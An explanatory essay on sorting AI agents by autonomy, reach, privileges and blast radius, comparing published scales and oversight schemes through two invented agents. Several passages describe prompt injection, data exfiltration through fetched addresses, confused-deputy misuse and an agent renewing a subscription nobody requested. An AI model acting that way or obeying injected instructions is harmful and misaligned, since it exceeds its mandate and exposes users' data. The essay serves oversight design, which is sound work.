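# Classifying AI agents by autonomy and reach to set proportionate oversight

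## What is being classified, and what is a tier for?

An AI agent is a system in which a model works towards a goal someone has set, using tools to choose and carry out actions over several steps. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program that powers chatbots, and the tools are software such as a web browser, a file system or a payment service. Companies already run agents that write code and answer customers. The United States cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), says agents are increasingly present in "mission-critical environments" and links new security risks to their autonomy and connections with other systems.

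Two agents built on the same model can need very different supervision. One might only read public web pages, while the other can change records that a business depends on. Governments, companies and researchers have therefore proposed schemes for sorting agents, so that supervision is focused where a failure would do harm, but they disagree about what to sort by.

Definitions of "agent" also differ. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI's emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *AI Agents in Action* (World Economic Forum, 2026), a handbook for companies adopting agents, contains a more practical test. If people can state the goal and the limits but not the steps, the job probably suits an agent. If someone has scripted every step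 in advance, the system is ordinary automation. This test doesn't establish whether a system is safe, since a fixed script with an administrator's password can also empty a database.

### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. A surrounding program, which engineers call the harness, turns that text into action. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the working folder and the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything back. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times,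 until the model returns a message without a tool request. By then the agent may have rewritten much of the user's code, and the final message may be only a small part of what it has produced.

The simplest form of memory is this growing prompt. A model can take in only so much text at once, so Codex replaces a long history with a shorter version when it passes a length limit. Other agents also keep notes between sessions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), treats such persistent memory as an added risk where the agent can see sensitive data.

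Codex sets permissions in two places, the prompt and a sandbox. Instructions in the prompt specify which folders the model may write to and when it must ask the user first. A model can misread or lose track of instructions, which is why IMDA advises companies to enforce human approval in the system itself where they can. A sandbox, an enclosed space meant to keep a program away from the rest of the machine, does not rely on the model following instructions. But Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, must enforce their own limits. Someone who writes "runs in a sandbox" on a form may therefore be describing only one of several tools. The reach stated on the form is the agent's declared reach, and what the agent can affect in operation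 is its effective reach.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and warns that a weakness in any of the other three can undo a well-trained model. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, concludes that testing the model alone is not enough to assess a deployed agent. In one result he cites, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, solved 48.1% of a set of coding problems by itself and 95.1% inside an agentic loop, beating the stronger GPT-4 without a loop. The test is old and narrow, and it measures skill rather than harm, but the difference makes it hard to justify classifying such a system by the name of its model. Classification should instead apply to an agent in a particular deployment. The World Economic Forum likewise recommends a separate authorisation record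 for each workflow, even where the underlying agent is the same.

### Two agents on one model

Two invented agents make the differences easier to see. Both run on the same model.

Agent A drafts notes. When a user types a question, it searches and reads public web pages, then writes a draft for the user to edit. It runs in a sandbox on the user's laptop and holds no passwords.

Agent B finds and merges duplicate customer records. It runs in the company's cloud, where a timer starts it at two each morning. Its credentials let it read, change and delete anything in the live customer database, and nobody is watching at that hour.

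| Dimension | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation mode (what sets the agent going) | A user's request | A schedule |
| Deployment locus (where it runs and who controls that place) | A sandbox on the user's laptop | The company's cloud |
| Connectivity (which outside systems, data sources and other agents it can exchange information with) | The public web | The live customer database |
| Privileges (what its credentials and permissions let it read, change, spend or delete) | Read web pages, write one draft | Read, change and delete any customer record |
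| Blast radius (the most damage one failure could do before someone stops it) | A misleading note | A corrupted or empty customer database by morning |

Deployment locus, connectivity and privileges determine an agent's reach, meaning everything it can affect. Blast radius depends on both reach and time. If B had to stop after every fifty merges and wait for a person to check them, one bad run would spoil fifty records instead of the whole table. Reversibility, meaning whether and how easily someone can undo an action, is separate from both reach and blast radius. A midnight backup would let the company restore the records but not recall the invoices already sent to the wrong customers.

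### Capability, autonomy, privileges and consequence

Capability is what the model could do given the chance. A and B are equally capable. A could write the command that deletes a customer table as well as B could, but it has no database to send it to. Privileges are what the agent is allowed to do, and companies seem to find them harder to define than capability. Those that worked with the World Economic Forum understood what an agent could do but struggled to define what it should have authority to do in a given context.

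Autonomy is how much an agent decides and does between the points where a person is involved. It can vary while privileges stay the same, and IMDA illustrates this with four versions of a coding agent. The most restricted can list the files in a folder but needs approval to open one. The second can search and read any file it chooses, but cannot change anything or contact outside systems. The third can browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step or by following a fixed procedure. The fourth browses, writes code, tests it and puts it into service independently. A rule based only on autonomy would group the second version, which can only search and read files, with the fourth, which can put code into service.

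The invented pair is even harder to compare. IMDA judges autonomy by how much freedom an agent's instructions leave it and how often a person steps in. A decides for itself what to search for and when it has read enough, but its user reads every draft. B may follow a ten-step procedure to the letter, with no person present at any point. Which is more autonomous depends on which criterion gets more weight, so the published autonomy scales need some way to weigh the two.

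Consequence is what happens if the agent makes a mistake, and it depends heavily on the agent's surroundings. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) contrasts a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both might make the same bad recommendation, but only the second can act on it. Likewise, if the company ran B on a test copy of the database, its errors would take somebody an hour to fix.

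### Risk and the two errors of oversight

Risk, in the usual definition, combines how often something goes wrong with how bad it is when it does:

risk = likelihood × severity

IMDA lists autonomy and task complexity under likelihood, because they make an agent's behaviour harder to predict. It lists the scope of the agent's actions, their reversibility and its access to sensitive data under severity. Access to external systems appears under both. An agent that can send requests to outside services may leak data or disrupt those services, and an agent that reads outside material may take in hostile instructions. The second risk is known as prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in a web page or an email and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Of the two invented agents, A is more exposed to this attack because it reads web pages, which anybody can write. B reads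 only customer records, although a customer can type anything into an address field, and a successful injection could do much more harm through B.

Suppose A gets one note in 50 wrong, and each bad note costs $20 of someone's time. Multiplying the failure rate by the cost gives an expected loss of 40 cents a run. Suppose B fails badly once in 10,000 runs, at a cost of $500,000. Its expected loss is $50 a run, which is 125 times A's, although it fails 200 times less often.

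The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood of failure is hard to estimate. The company can read B's permissions off a screen and make a fair guess at severity, but it would take 27 years to observe 10,000 nightly runs. This is one reason for a scheme to rely on what an agent can reach rather than how often it fails. A firm that could not survive a $500,000 loss should also worry about B more than the average loss of $50 a run suggests.

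Oversight means the checks on an agent: approval, monitoring, audit, testing and the power to stop it. Proportionality is the principle that the burden of these checks should match the risk they reduce, so a burdensome check that catches nothing is disproportionate even on a dangerous agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a scheme can fail this principle by burdening low-impact systems unduly or by leaving high-impact ones with too few safeguards. The company makes the first error if A's user must approve every page the agent opens, and the second if nobody ever looks at B's log.

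The first error wastes time and can also lead to the second, because reviewers have limited attention. Anthropic reports that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission prompts, and the World Economic Forum warns that frequent checkpoints may turn into routine approvals. IMDA calls continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. These are practitioners' observations, not measurements, but it is plausible that people who have spent the morning approving A's page visits are less likely to catch B's one bad deletion. A company sees every week the hours it loses to needless approvals but notices missing oversight only after an accident, so everyday pressure inside the firm probably favours lighter checks.

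### Taxonomies, profiles, scores and tiers

Classifying agents can produce a taxonomy, a profile, a score or a tier, and each serves a different purpose. A taxonomy is an unranked set of kinds, such as coding agents and customer-service agents. A profile describes one agent on several dimensions and keeps them separate, as the table of A and B does. A score reduces a profile to a number or a level. A tier is a class of agents to which the same oversight duties apply, so unlike the other three, it determines what people must do.

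Combining several properties of an agent into one level loses information. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's "efficacy", its power to affect the world, by combining the strength of its influence with the kind of environment it acts in. They assign level E.3 both to an agent with limited power over physical objects and to an agent with middling power that acts only through human intermediaries. These agents need different checks because the first can cause physical damage directly, while people may follow the second's advice too readily. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the levels as heuristics that need refining for particular sectors.

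Which form is useful depends on who will use it. A developer often does not know where customers will put its agent, so it can offer a taxonomy and the technical half of a profile, which lists the tools the agent supports, its known limits and its intended use. The deploying company has to fill in the rest. In the World Economic Forum's version, the Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, the deployer defines the agent's role, its authority and the events that need a checkpoint, and the risk and compliance staff approve the result. An insurer wants a score because it has to set a premium. A regulator wants tiers because a legal duty has to apply to a defined class of agents.

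Companies also build tiers for themselves. IMDA describes Dayos, an automation firm that put an agent in charge of its internal IT requests. The firm scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, including password resets, fell into the lowest tier. The agent resolves these with the user, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as corrections to the chart of accounts, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software into live use.

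Dayos assigned tiers to kinds of action rather than to agents, so a single agent falls under three regimes. The company that owns B could do the same, letting B flag duplicates freely but having a person approve each deletion. Dayos's third question concerns how much effort checking takes, while the other two concern harm. It is hard to judge whether the firm drew its lines in the right places, because the published figures cover the share of requests in each tier and a saving of $121,000 a year in licence fees, but not errors. The lowest tier rests on the claim that everything in it is fully reversible, which is not always true of a password reset. An engineer can reset the password again within a minute, but if the agent gave the first new password to an impostor, a second reset does not undo what the impostor has read.

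## How do schemes rank agents by autonomy?

Dayos asked three questions about every type of request, but most autonomy scales rest on just one, which is how much the system does before a person has to step in. Engineers ranked machines this way long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied underwater vehicles whose arms and sensors an operator controls from a distance. Their ten levels run from full human control to full computer control. Around the middle, the computer proposes an action and waits for approval. A little higher, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action in time. At the top, it decides and acts alone, and the operator may never find out.

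Researchers who study how people work with machines have long doubted that a single scale of autonomy is enough. Sheridan himself helped to revise it. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) asked which functions of a system to automate and how far to automate each, so one machine can have different levels of automation for different functions. Shneiderman (2020) separates automation from human control and wants designers to aim for high levels of both. For instance, a coding agent might work alone for an hour in a folder where the user can inspect and reverse every change. Jamieson and Skraaning are harsher and call levels of automation "a model of questionable predictive value". They were writing about design guidance for highly automated systems, not AI agents, but the same doubt applies to inferring an agent's risk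 from its level of autonomy.

### What the driving levels take for granted

The best-known scale of this kind is for cars. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard usually called J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). The levels divide the work of driving between the driver and the system, including the job of taking over when the system cannot continue. They reflect the role each has by design rather than actual behaviour, so a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip.

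The important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* gives traffic jam assist as an example of level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take control. At level 3 the system does all the driving, but only within its operational design domain, which Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains as when and where a feature is designed to function. A domain might be motorways in dry weather below a certain speed. The manufacturer sets both the domain and the level, so a car's level is partly the manufacturer's own claim.

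A general-purpose agent may have no such domain. Engineers can list most of what driving involves, but a user can ask an agent with a browser and a command line to do tasks as different as comparing mortgages and repairing a server. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel nevertheless adapted the SAE levels to agents. In their version, as Lassiter and Bent describe it, an agent at level 4 can do every task independently "in certain circumstances". Agent B's owner could write those circumstances down, because B does one job on one database. Probably nobody has written them down for a general assistant, and until someone does, nobody can check whether it is at level 4.

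### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) avoid this difficulty by ranking the user's role instead of the agent's tasks. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. To hold everything else constant, they imagine one agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents on the user's computer. The user always asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

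At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page on request, and acts only when the user invokes it or accepts its suggestion. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent plan together and divide the tasks, so the agent might read reports while the user analyses the data. The user can edit the agent's work directly and take over at any time.

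At level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user questions, such as which literature to explore further. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may be unable to take control or edit the output directly. At level 4 the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. In the example, the agent chooses the datasets itself and asks the user only for a login and a yes or no on the report's format. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise influence the work.

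Since the model, tools and request stay the same throughout, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. The claim is convincing when the developer wants to restrain a capable agent, because adding a checkpoint is enough. It needs more care when the developer wants to give a weak agent more autonomy. Removing every checkpoint puts the agent at level 5 by Feng and colleagues' definition, because nobody interrupts it, but does not make it able to finish the report alone.

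They do not recommend level 5 for most purposes, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to correct them. They make exceptions for material so complex that a user's intervention makes the result worse, and for closed environments where the agent's actions cannot affect the outside world.

They also propose using the levels in an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply, perhaps through a quicker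 procedure if the change was small. Other developers could read the certificate before connecting their own agents. A group of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a group of level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it.

### Ranking by accountability or by program control

A certificate would state how much an agent can do without its user, but not how much its owner should allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by staff at the oil company ExxonMobil, provides a scale for deciding how much to allow. It defines an agent's Allowed Autonomy Level by the accountability an organisation is willing to assume for it. A separate capability rating, from C1 to C5, sets the highest level an agent can be given. Reviewers start at that level and apply the company's existing risk assessment. If the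 risk is unacceptable, they consider a lower level. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the lowest level, the developers must redesign the system.

Two of the company's systems show the effect. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is capable enough for A4, but the company runs it at A3, with a person approving consequential actions, because a badly judged repair could corrupt data that other systems depend on. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company limits it to advice, at A2, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates for either system, so the cases show that a company can apply the scheme but not whether it chose the right levels. Reviewers also make the hard judgement about risk outside the scale, using a questionnaire, and the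 level records their decision.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much of the program's course the model controls. On the lowest step the program simply prints what the model wrote. On the highest, the model writes new code and runs it. The three scales look alike when set side by side:

| Step | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: the person's job | Mitchell and colleagues: what the model controls |
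|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | A1, "hands on": call the agent for one small task at a time | Nothing in the program's course |
| 2 | Collaborator | A2, "instructions on": decide and act on the agent's advice | Which path the program takes |
| 3 | Consultant | A3, "eyes on": supervise a workflow that the agent carries out | Which tool to run, and with what inputs |
| 4 | Approver | A4, "mind on": set goals and limits in advance | Which step comes next, and when to stop |
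| 5 | Observer | A5, "mind off": set policies | New code, which it writes and runs |

The rows do not match, however. A coding agent that writes a script and runs it only after the user has approved the command is on Mitchell and colleagues' top step but near the bottom of Feng and colleagues' scale. The same label can also mean different things. Lassiter and Bent reproduce an older scale by Morris and colleagues in which the AI is the "consultant" at level 2, whereas Feng and colleagues use that name for the user at level 3. A contract that requires "no more than level 3" therefore means little unless it names the scale.

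Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build agents at the top step. They collected claims about agents from research, marketing, surveys and news, sorted the benefits and risks under fourteen values, such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how each changes as people give up control. Efficiency can improve or suffer, but risks to safety, security and privacy grow. Their most specific argument is that an agent that writes its own code may open a breach its developers did not foresee. On the first four steps, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties.

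This is a reasoned review, not a count of harms, so it is better evidence that risk rises with autonomy than of how much it rises. Mitchell and colleagues also recall a false alarm in 1980, when computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were coming and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. The episode is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but it has less bearing on an agent that writes a throwaway script in a sandbox. Their introduction might exempt that agent, because it defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", and a sandbox may count as such a constraint. However, their table of levels omits that condition and would put many ordinary coding agents in the forbidden class.

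Mitchell and colleagues argue that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most things people can. They acknowledge that its supporters expect it to help with problems such as hunger and climate change, and that some think it would have to be fully autonomous.

### Measuring a level

An agent's autonomy level is only its developer's claim until someone checks it. According to Lassiter and Bent, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which test how well an agent does a task rather than how much a person has to be involved. Two other methods come closer to measuring what the scales describe.

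One way to rank agents by autonomy is to read their code. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. They read the orchestration code, which passes messages between models, tools and users. Three raters scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how its agents interact, how often it consults a person, and how well a person can see what it is doing. Much of this depends on a few settings. One determines whether an agent asks for human input always, only about when to finish, or never. Another determines whether code runs inside a container, a kind of sandbox, or directly on the machine.

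The method takes few resources and doesn't require running a risky agent. Eight of the ten applications received the highest score for actions because they could run arbitrary code, and seven received the highest score for human involvement. Developers mostly kept the framework's default settings, which suggests that safer defaults would spread widely.

The raters agreed fairly well overall, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement fell to 0.30 for actions, so the method was least reliable on the attribute that matters most to someone worried about damage. Developers can write their own tools or bring in other frameworks, and a reader of the AutoGen settings may not see what those tools do. A setting can also make a system look more supervised than it is, since one agent may talk to the user while it directs several others that never do.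 Orchestration code may not show what a login permits, either. B's code might show a connection to the customer database, but the database's own settings determine whether B's login can delete a record.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but object that it does not capture how user and agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation" to find the least user involvement an agent needs to succeed. Testers choose a pass mark, say 90% of a set of tasks, and first run the agent alone. If it passes, it is at level 5. Otherwise, they run it again with a user who approves or rejects actions, as at level 4, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The user, who may be a person or another AI system, records every intervention. Five rounds take considerable resources, so testers can start at the level they expect and work up or down.

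This test has a problem that follows from Feng and colleagues' own distinction. An agent can fail alone because its developer designed it to wait for a person, or because it is bad at the task. Suppose B ruins one merge in five when it works alone, but passes once a person has corrected its plan. The test puts B at level 3, although nothing in its design makes it consult anyone and it still runs every night with nobody there. A low result for such an agent is a reason for more supervision, not less. Testers would also need to record whether the agent stopped to ask or carried on and got the answer wrong.

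### Agents A and B on the scale

As designed, B belongs at level 5. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. A timer starts B, so its user is presumably the employee who set the schedule, and that employee is asleep when B runs. The company can read the log in the morning or switch B off, but B never asks for approval.

A is harder to place. Its user edits every draft, which resembles level 2. But A consults nobody between receiving the question and producing the draft, and Feng and colleagues illustrate level 5 with an agent that turns a single request into a finished report. If the level depends on what happens while the agent works, A is at level 5 too, and an agent that can produce a misleading note has the same level as one that can empty a database.

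A small change makes the ranking worse. Suppose the company requires B to message a duty manager before deleting any record with an unpaid invoice. B now has an approver and drops to level 4, below A. The checkpoint is worth having, but B's credentials haven't changed, and it can still wrongly merge or delete every other record without asking. Feng and colleagues give a more extreme example, an agent that can use only a calculator and runs all day without supervision. They describe it as high in autonomy but low in "agency", their word for the capacity to act, which depends on the agent's tools.

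They could fairly reply that they meant the scale to describe control, not risk. They treat autonomy and agency as separate ways to govern agents, and a certificate would apply only to a particular set of tools in a particular environment. They also warn against judging an agent's risk directly from its level. For example, they write that a level 4 agent that can earn money for itself once a user clicks "approve" poses a similar risk to a level 5 agent that needs no click.

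The reply answers the objection that the scale is wrong, but Feng and colleagues do not always separate control from risk themselves. They suggest that agents certified at levels 4 and 5 may need more rigorous evaluation of their long-term planning, and that a level 3 certificate could support an argument that an agent is safe in some high-stakes settings because it will consult its user. Both suggestions are reasonable if the evaluator also knows what the agent can affect, which is why other schemes add access and consequence to autonomy. B's owner would learn from a level 4 certificate that B sometimes stops to ask, but would have to look at B's credentials to find out what it could delete without asking.

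## How do schemes describe what an agent can reach?

B's owner could tell from its credentials what it can change in the database, but an agent's reach also depends on where it runs and what it connects to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, offers three measures. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with security controls in force. Its maximum completed effect is the worst outcome it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Pausing B for a check after every fifty merges would reduce its maximum completed effect but leave its reachable surface unchanged.

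To estimate any of these, a reviewer needs to know what starts the agent, where it runs, what it connects to, what it is allowed to change and how far a failure could spread. An outsider can partly check each of these facts, but any of them can be misleading.

### What starts the agent and where it runs

A person, a schedule, an event or the agent itself can start a run. If no person starts it, nobody is there to notice that the timing is bad. An event trigger may also let a stranger choose when the agent runs. For example, if an agent runs whenever an email arrives, anyone who can send it an email can start it. OpenAI advises companies to log who or what started each task, and an auditor can compare that log with the trigger settings.

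However, initiation mode describes only how a run starts. If an employee launches a database clean-up by hand at five o'clock and goes home, by midnight the run is as unattended as B. An agent that posts the weather on an office screen each morning starts itself, yet it is almost harmless.

An agent's deployment locus, or where it runs, is usually a sandbox, a user's device, a company's own systems or a provider's cloud. The agent may be able to use whatever else is there, such as files on the same disk or a logged-in browser. The locus also affects who can switch the agent off. A company can inspect its own machines but may have to rely on a provider's evidence about the provider's cloud.

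The label "runs on a laptop" can badly understate what an agent can reach. Suppose a developer runs a coding agent on a laptop that holds a saved login to the company's cloud account. If the agent can run any command the developer can, it can delete a server in another country. Conversely, OpenAI describes hybrid arrangements in which an agent's harness runs remotely but uses tools or gateways inside the company's network. The company is still responsible for managing those gateways, even when a remote agent sends the request.

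### Connections and permissions

An agent may have no connections, or it may connect to internal tools, the public web, outside services or other agents. Connections can let hostile instructions in and private data out. An outsider can check them by listing the connected tools and comparing the list with network traffic. The check needs repeating because an update can give a read-only connector the ability to write.

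An agent with "read-only web access" can still send information out, because fetching a page means sending a request to an address, and the address can contain text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that any tool able to request a page, load an image or show the user a link can pass stolen information to an attacker. Agent A can't send email, but a hostile page could contain instructions to fetch an address with the user's question written into it.

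Privileges usually range from reading, through drafting and changing, to deleting and spending. They limit what a mistaken or hijacked agent can do, and they are probably the easiest dimension to verify, because the affected system enforces them and its administrator can list them. They don't account for the purpose of an action. In an example from OpenAI, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep the work going. The vendor and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to enter a contract.

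### How far a failure spreads

Reviewers have to estimate blast radius from the agent's reach, how fast it acts and how long people need to stop it, whereas they can read the other four directly as settings. Companies can express blast radius in money, records or customers affected. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use broader categories for an agent's impact: minor changes are local and temporary, intermediate ones persist across several systems, and comprehensive ones approach full control of the environment.

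An outsider could test an estimate by introducing a fault into a copy of the system and counting the records damaged before staff stop the agent. Relying on an off-switch can make the estimate too low. OpenAI points out that ending a task may not cancel an access token that another service already holds, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. Relying on human approval can also make the estimate too low. If an agent drafts replies to confidential customer cases, a person who checks each reply controls what is sent, but the agent has already read the files and may have another way to disclose them.

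### AWS's four scopes

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025 by Amazon's cloud-computing company, AWS, combines several of these dimensions. It defines agency as the range of actions a system may take, including which other systems it can use and what it can modify in them, and autonomy as how freely the system acts within that range. AWS illustrates the matrix's four scopes with an agent that arranges meetings.

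In Scope 1, "no agency", a person asks for a suitable time. The agent follows a fixed procedure to read the calendars and suggest a slot, and the person makes the booking. In Scope 2, "prescribed agency", the agent offers to send the invitation but waits for approval. In Scope 3, "supervised agency", a person asks for a meeting and the agent books it without waiting for approval. In Scope 4, "full agency", nobody makes a request. The agent reads in the summary of an earlier meeting that six people agreed to meet on Friday, then finds a slot and books it.

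AWS recommends more controls as the scope increases. Logging starts with a local record of activity, then adds human approvals in Scope 2, every action and the agent's reasoning in Scope 3, and continuous analysis of the agent's behaviour in Scope 4. Identity checks also become stricter, to prevent the "confused deputy problem", in which someone gets an agent to do something they have no right to do themselves. For example, an employee who cannot open the payroll file might ask an agent with access to open it.

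The four scopes are easy to understand, but they combine agency and autonomy in a single scale. AWS acknowledges that an agent can have high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse, but its table gives both the same rating in each scope: "none" in Scope 1, "limited" in Scope 2, "high" in Scope 3 and "full" in Scope 4. An agent with broad database permissions that asks before every change would fall in Scope 2, next to the assistant that asks before sending an invitation.

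Neither A nor B fits the scopes well. A chooses its own searches, so it does not follow the fixed path of Scope 1, but it changes nothing outside its draft. B belongs in Scope 4 because a timer starts it, although it works on only one database. If a clerk started B before leaving the office, it would move to Scope 3, even though it would have the same credentials and still run with nobody there.

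In another post, AWS describes the matrix as a way to decide how strict an agent's external controls should be, based on its autonomy. The matrix is a reasonable starting point, but it would assign the strictest controls to a calendar agent that starts on its own, even though the agent's worst mistake might be scheduling an unwanted meeting.

### Separating what an agent can do from how freely it acts

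Huang (2025) makes a similar criticism in *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. He also objects to the label "no agency" for read-only agents. Such an agent still decides which sources to open and how to combine them, and it can expose personal data or help an attacker map a company's systems.

Huang's alternative is a grid of nine cells. One axis shows whether an agent reads, writes or does both, and the other shows whether its independence is low, medium or high. He calls the second axis "agency level", but it corresponds to what AWS calls autonomy.

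His example of a highly independent agent with read-only access is a fraud detector that examines millions of transactions a day and alerts staff, but cannot block a payment. A configuration agent is in the middle of the grid because it can change test systems freely but needs approval to change live ones. The most dangerous cell contains a security agent that investigates attacks, suspends accounts and disconnects machines without waiting for approval.

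The grid describes the fraud detector better than AWS's scopes do, because it can show high independence without implying that the agent can change things. Huang considers this agent inherently less risky than one that writes with approval, but the score he attaches to the grid ranks it as riskier. The "write-only" row is also unclear, because Huang's configuration agent reads system measurements and configuration files. "Write-only" here means that the agent writes without reading sensitive application data.

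Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, propose a more detailed grid for regulated settings such as public administration. They use Feng and colleagues' five user roles as the autonomy axis and add a second axis with five levels of agency. At level 1, the model only works on text that someone supplies. Level 2 adds safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form. Level 3 adds reading from outside sources. Level 4 adds changes that are easy to undo, such as drafts and pending records, and level 5 adds changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

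Safin and Balta argue that a designer cannot choose an agent's levels of autonomy and agency independently. As autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct errors, so the agent works reliably only if its agency is limited to what the model can handle alone. Safin and Balta consider an agent that reads new legislation all day and posts briefings workable even under strict rules. They also accept a powerful agent that a person directs at each step. An agent that files contracts alone faces the highest barriers.

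This grid separates the two invented agents, which the autonomy scale could not do. Even if A counts as fully autonomous, it has level 3 agency because it reads the web and writes only a local draft. B has level 5 agency unless its records are easy to restore.

The grid also shows a way to make B safer. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, not of whoever authorises it, so a manager's signature does not make a deletion easier to undo. Write staging would make B's changes easier to undo, because B would put its proposed merges in a pending list and the live records would change only when someone promoted the list. That would lower B to level 4, provided B could not promote its own entries. Another tactic, tool fencing, makes the tool itself reject forbidden requests.

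Some of the definitions would cause problems in a security review. Safin and Balta count an extra tool as extra agency only if it expands what the agent can accomplish for its task. An email tool that B does not need might leave B's level unchanged, even though a hijacker could use it to send customer data away. They advise removing surplus tools, but a reviewer might not be able to tell from the level that B has one. The levels are also cumulative, so a reviewer cannot tell from level 5 whether an agent can read the open web or only write to one internal database.

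One of Safin and Balta's worked examples shows how hard reversibility is to judge. A public body's agent sorts incoming documents and emails them to the responsible department. They rate the emails as reversible, partly because human recipients can correct mistakes. But forwarding a misdirected document does not undo the disclosure to the first recipient, and these documents fall under data protection rules. Safin and Balta report no error rate for the system and describe the curves that separate workable from unworkable designs as qualitative.

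### A profile of four properties

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep four properties separate: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Each scale runs from 0 to 5. Goal complexity starts with systems that have no goal, passes through those that can divide a goal into subgoals, and ends with those that generate their own goals without limit. Generality runs from no useful task, through a single speciality, to every cognitive task a person can do. They rated four systems:

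| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help but can affect only a game, so its efficacy is 1. ChatGPT-3.5 is much more general, but it influences the world only through the people who read its answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet can carry out long sequences of actions and operate other software, which raises its autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity above ChatGPT's. Waymo's car only drives, but its actions on the road may be irreversible. AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy rating, and ranking the systems on a single scale of how agentic they are would not explain why they need different supervision.

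The properties also call for different kinds of oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link autonomy to the intensity of monitoring and efficacy to the strength of safety measures. A complex goal makes it harder to check whether the agent is doing what its owner intended, and generality affects whether rules for one sector are enough. *Nature* published a version of the profile in August 2026. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on that version, contrasts an air traffic management system that has complex goals in one field with a household assistant that does simple tasks in many.

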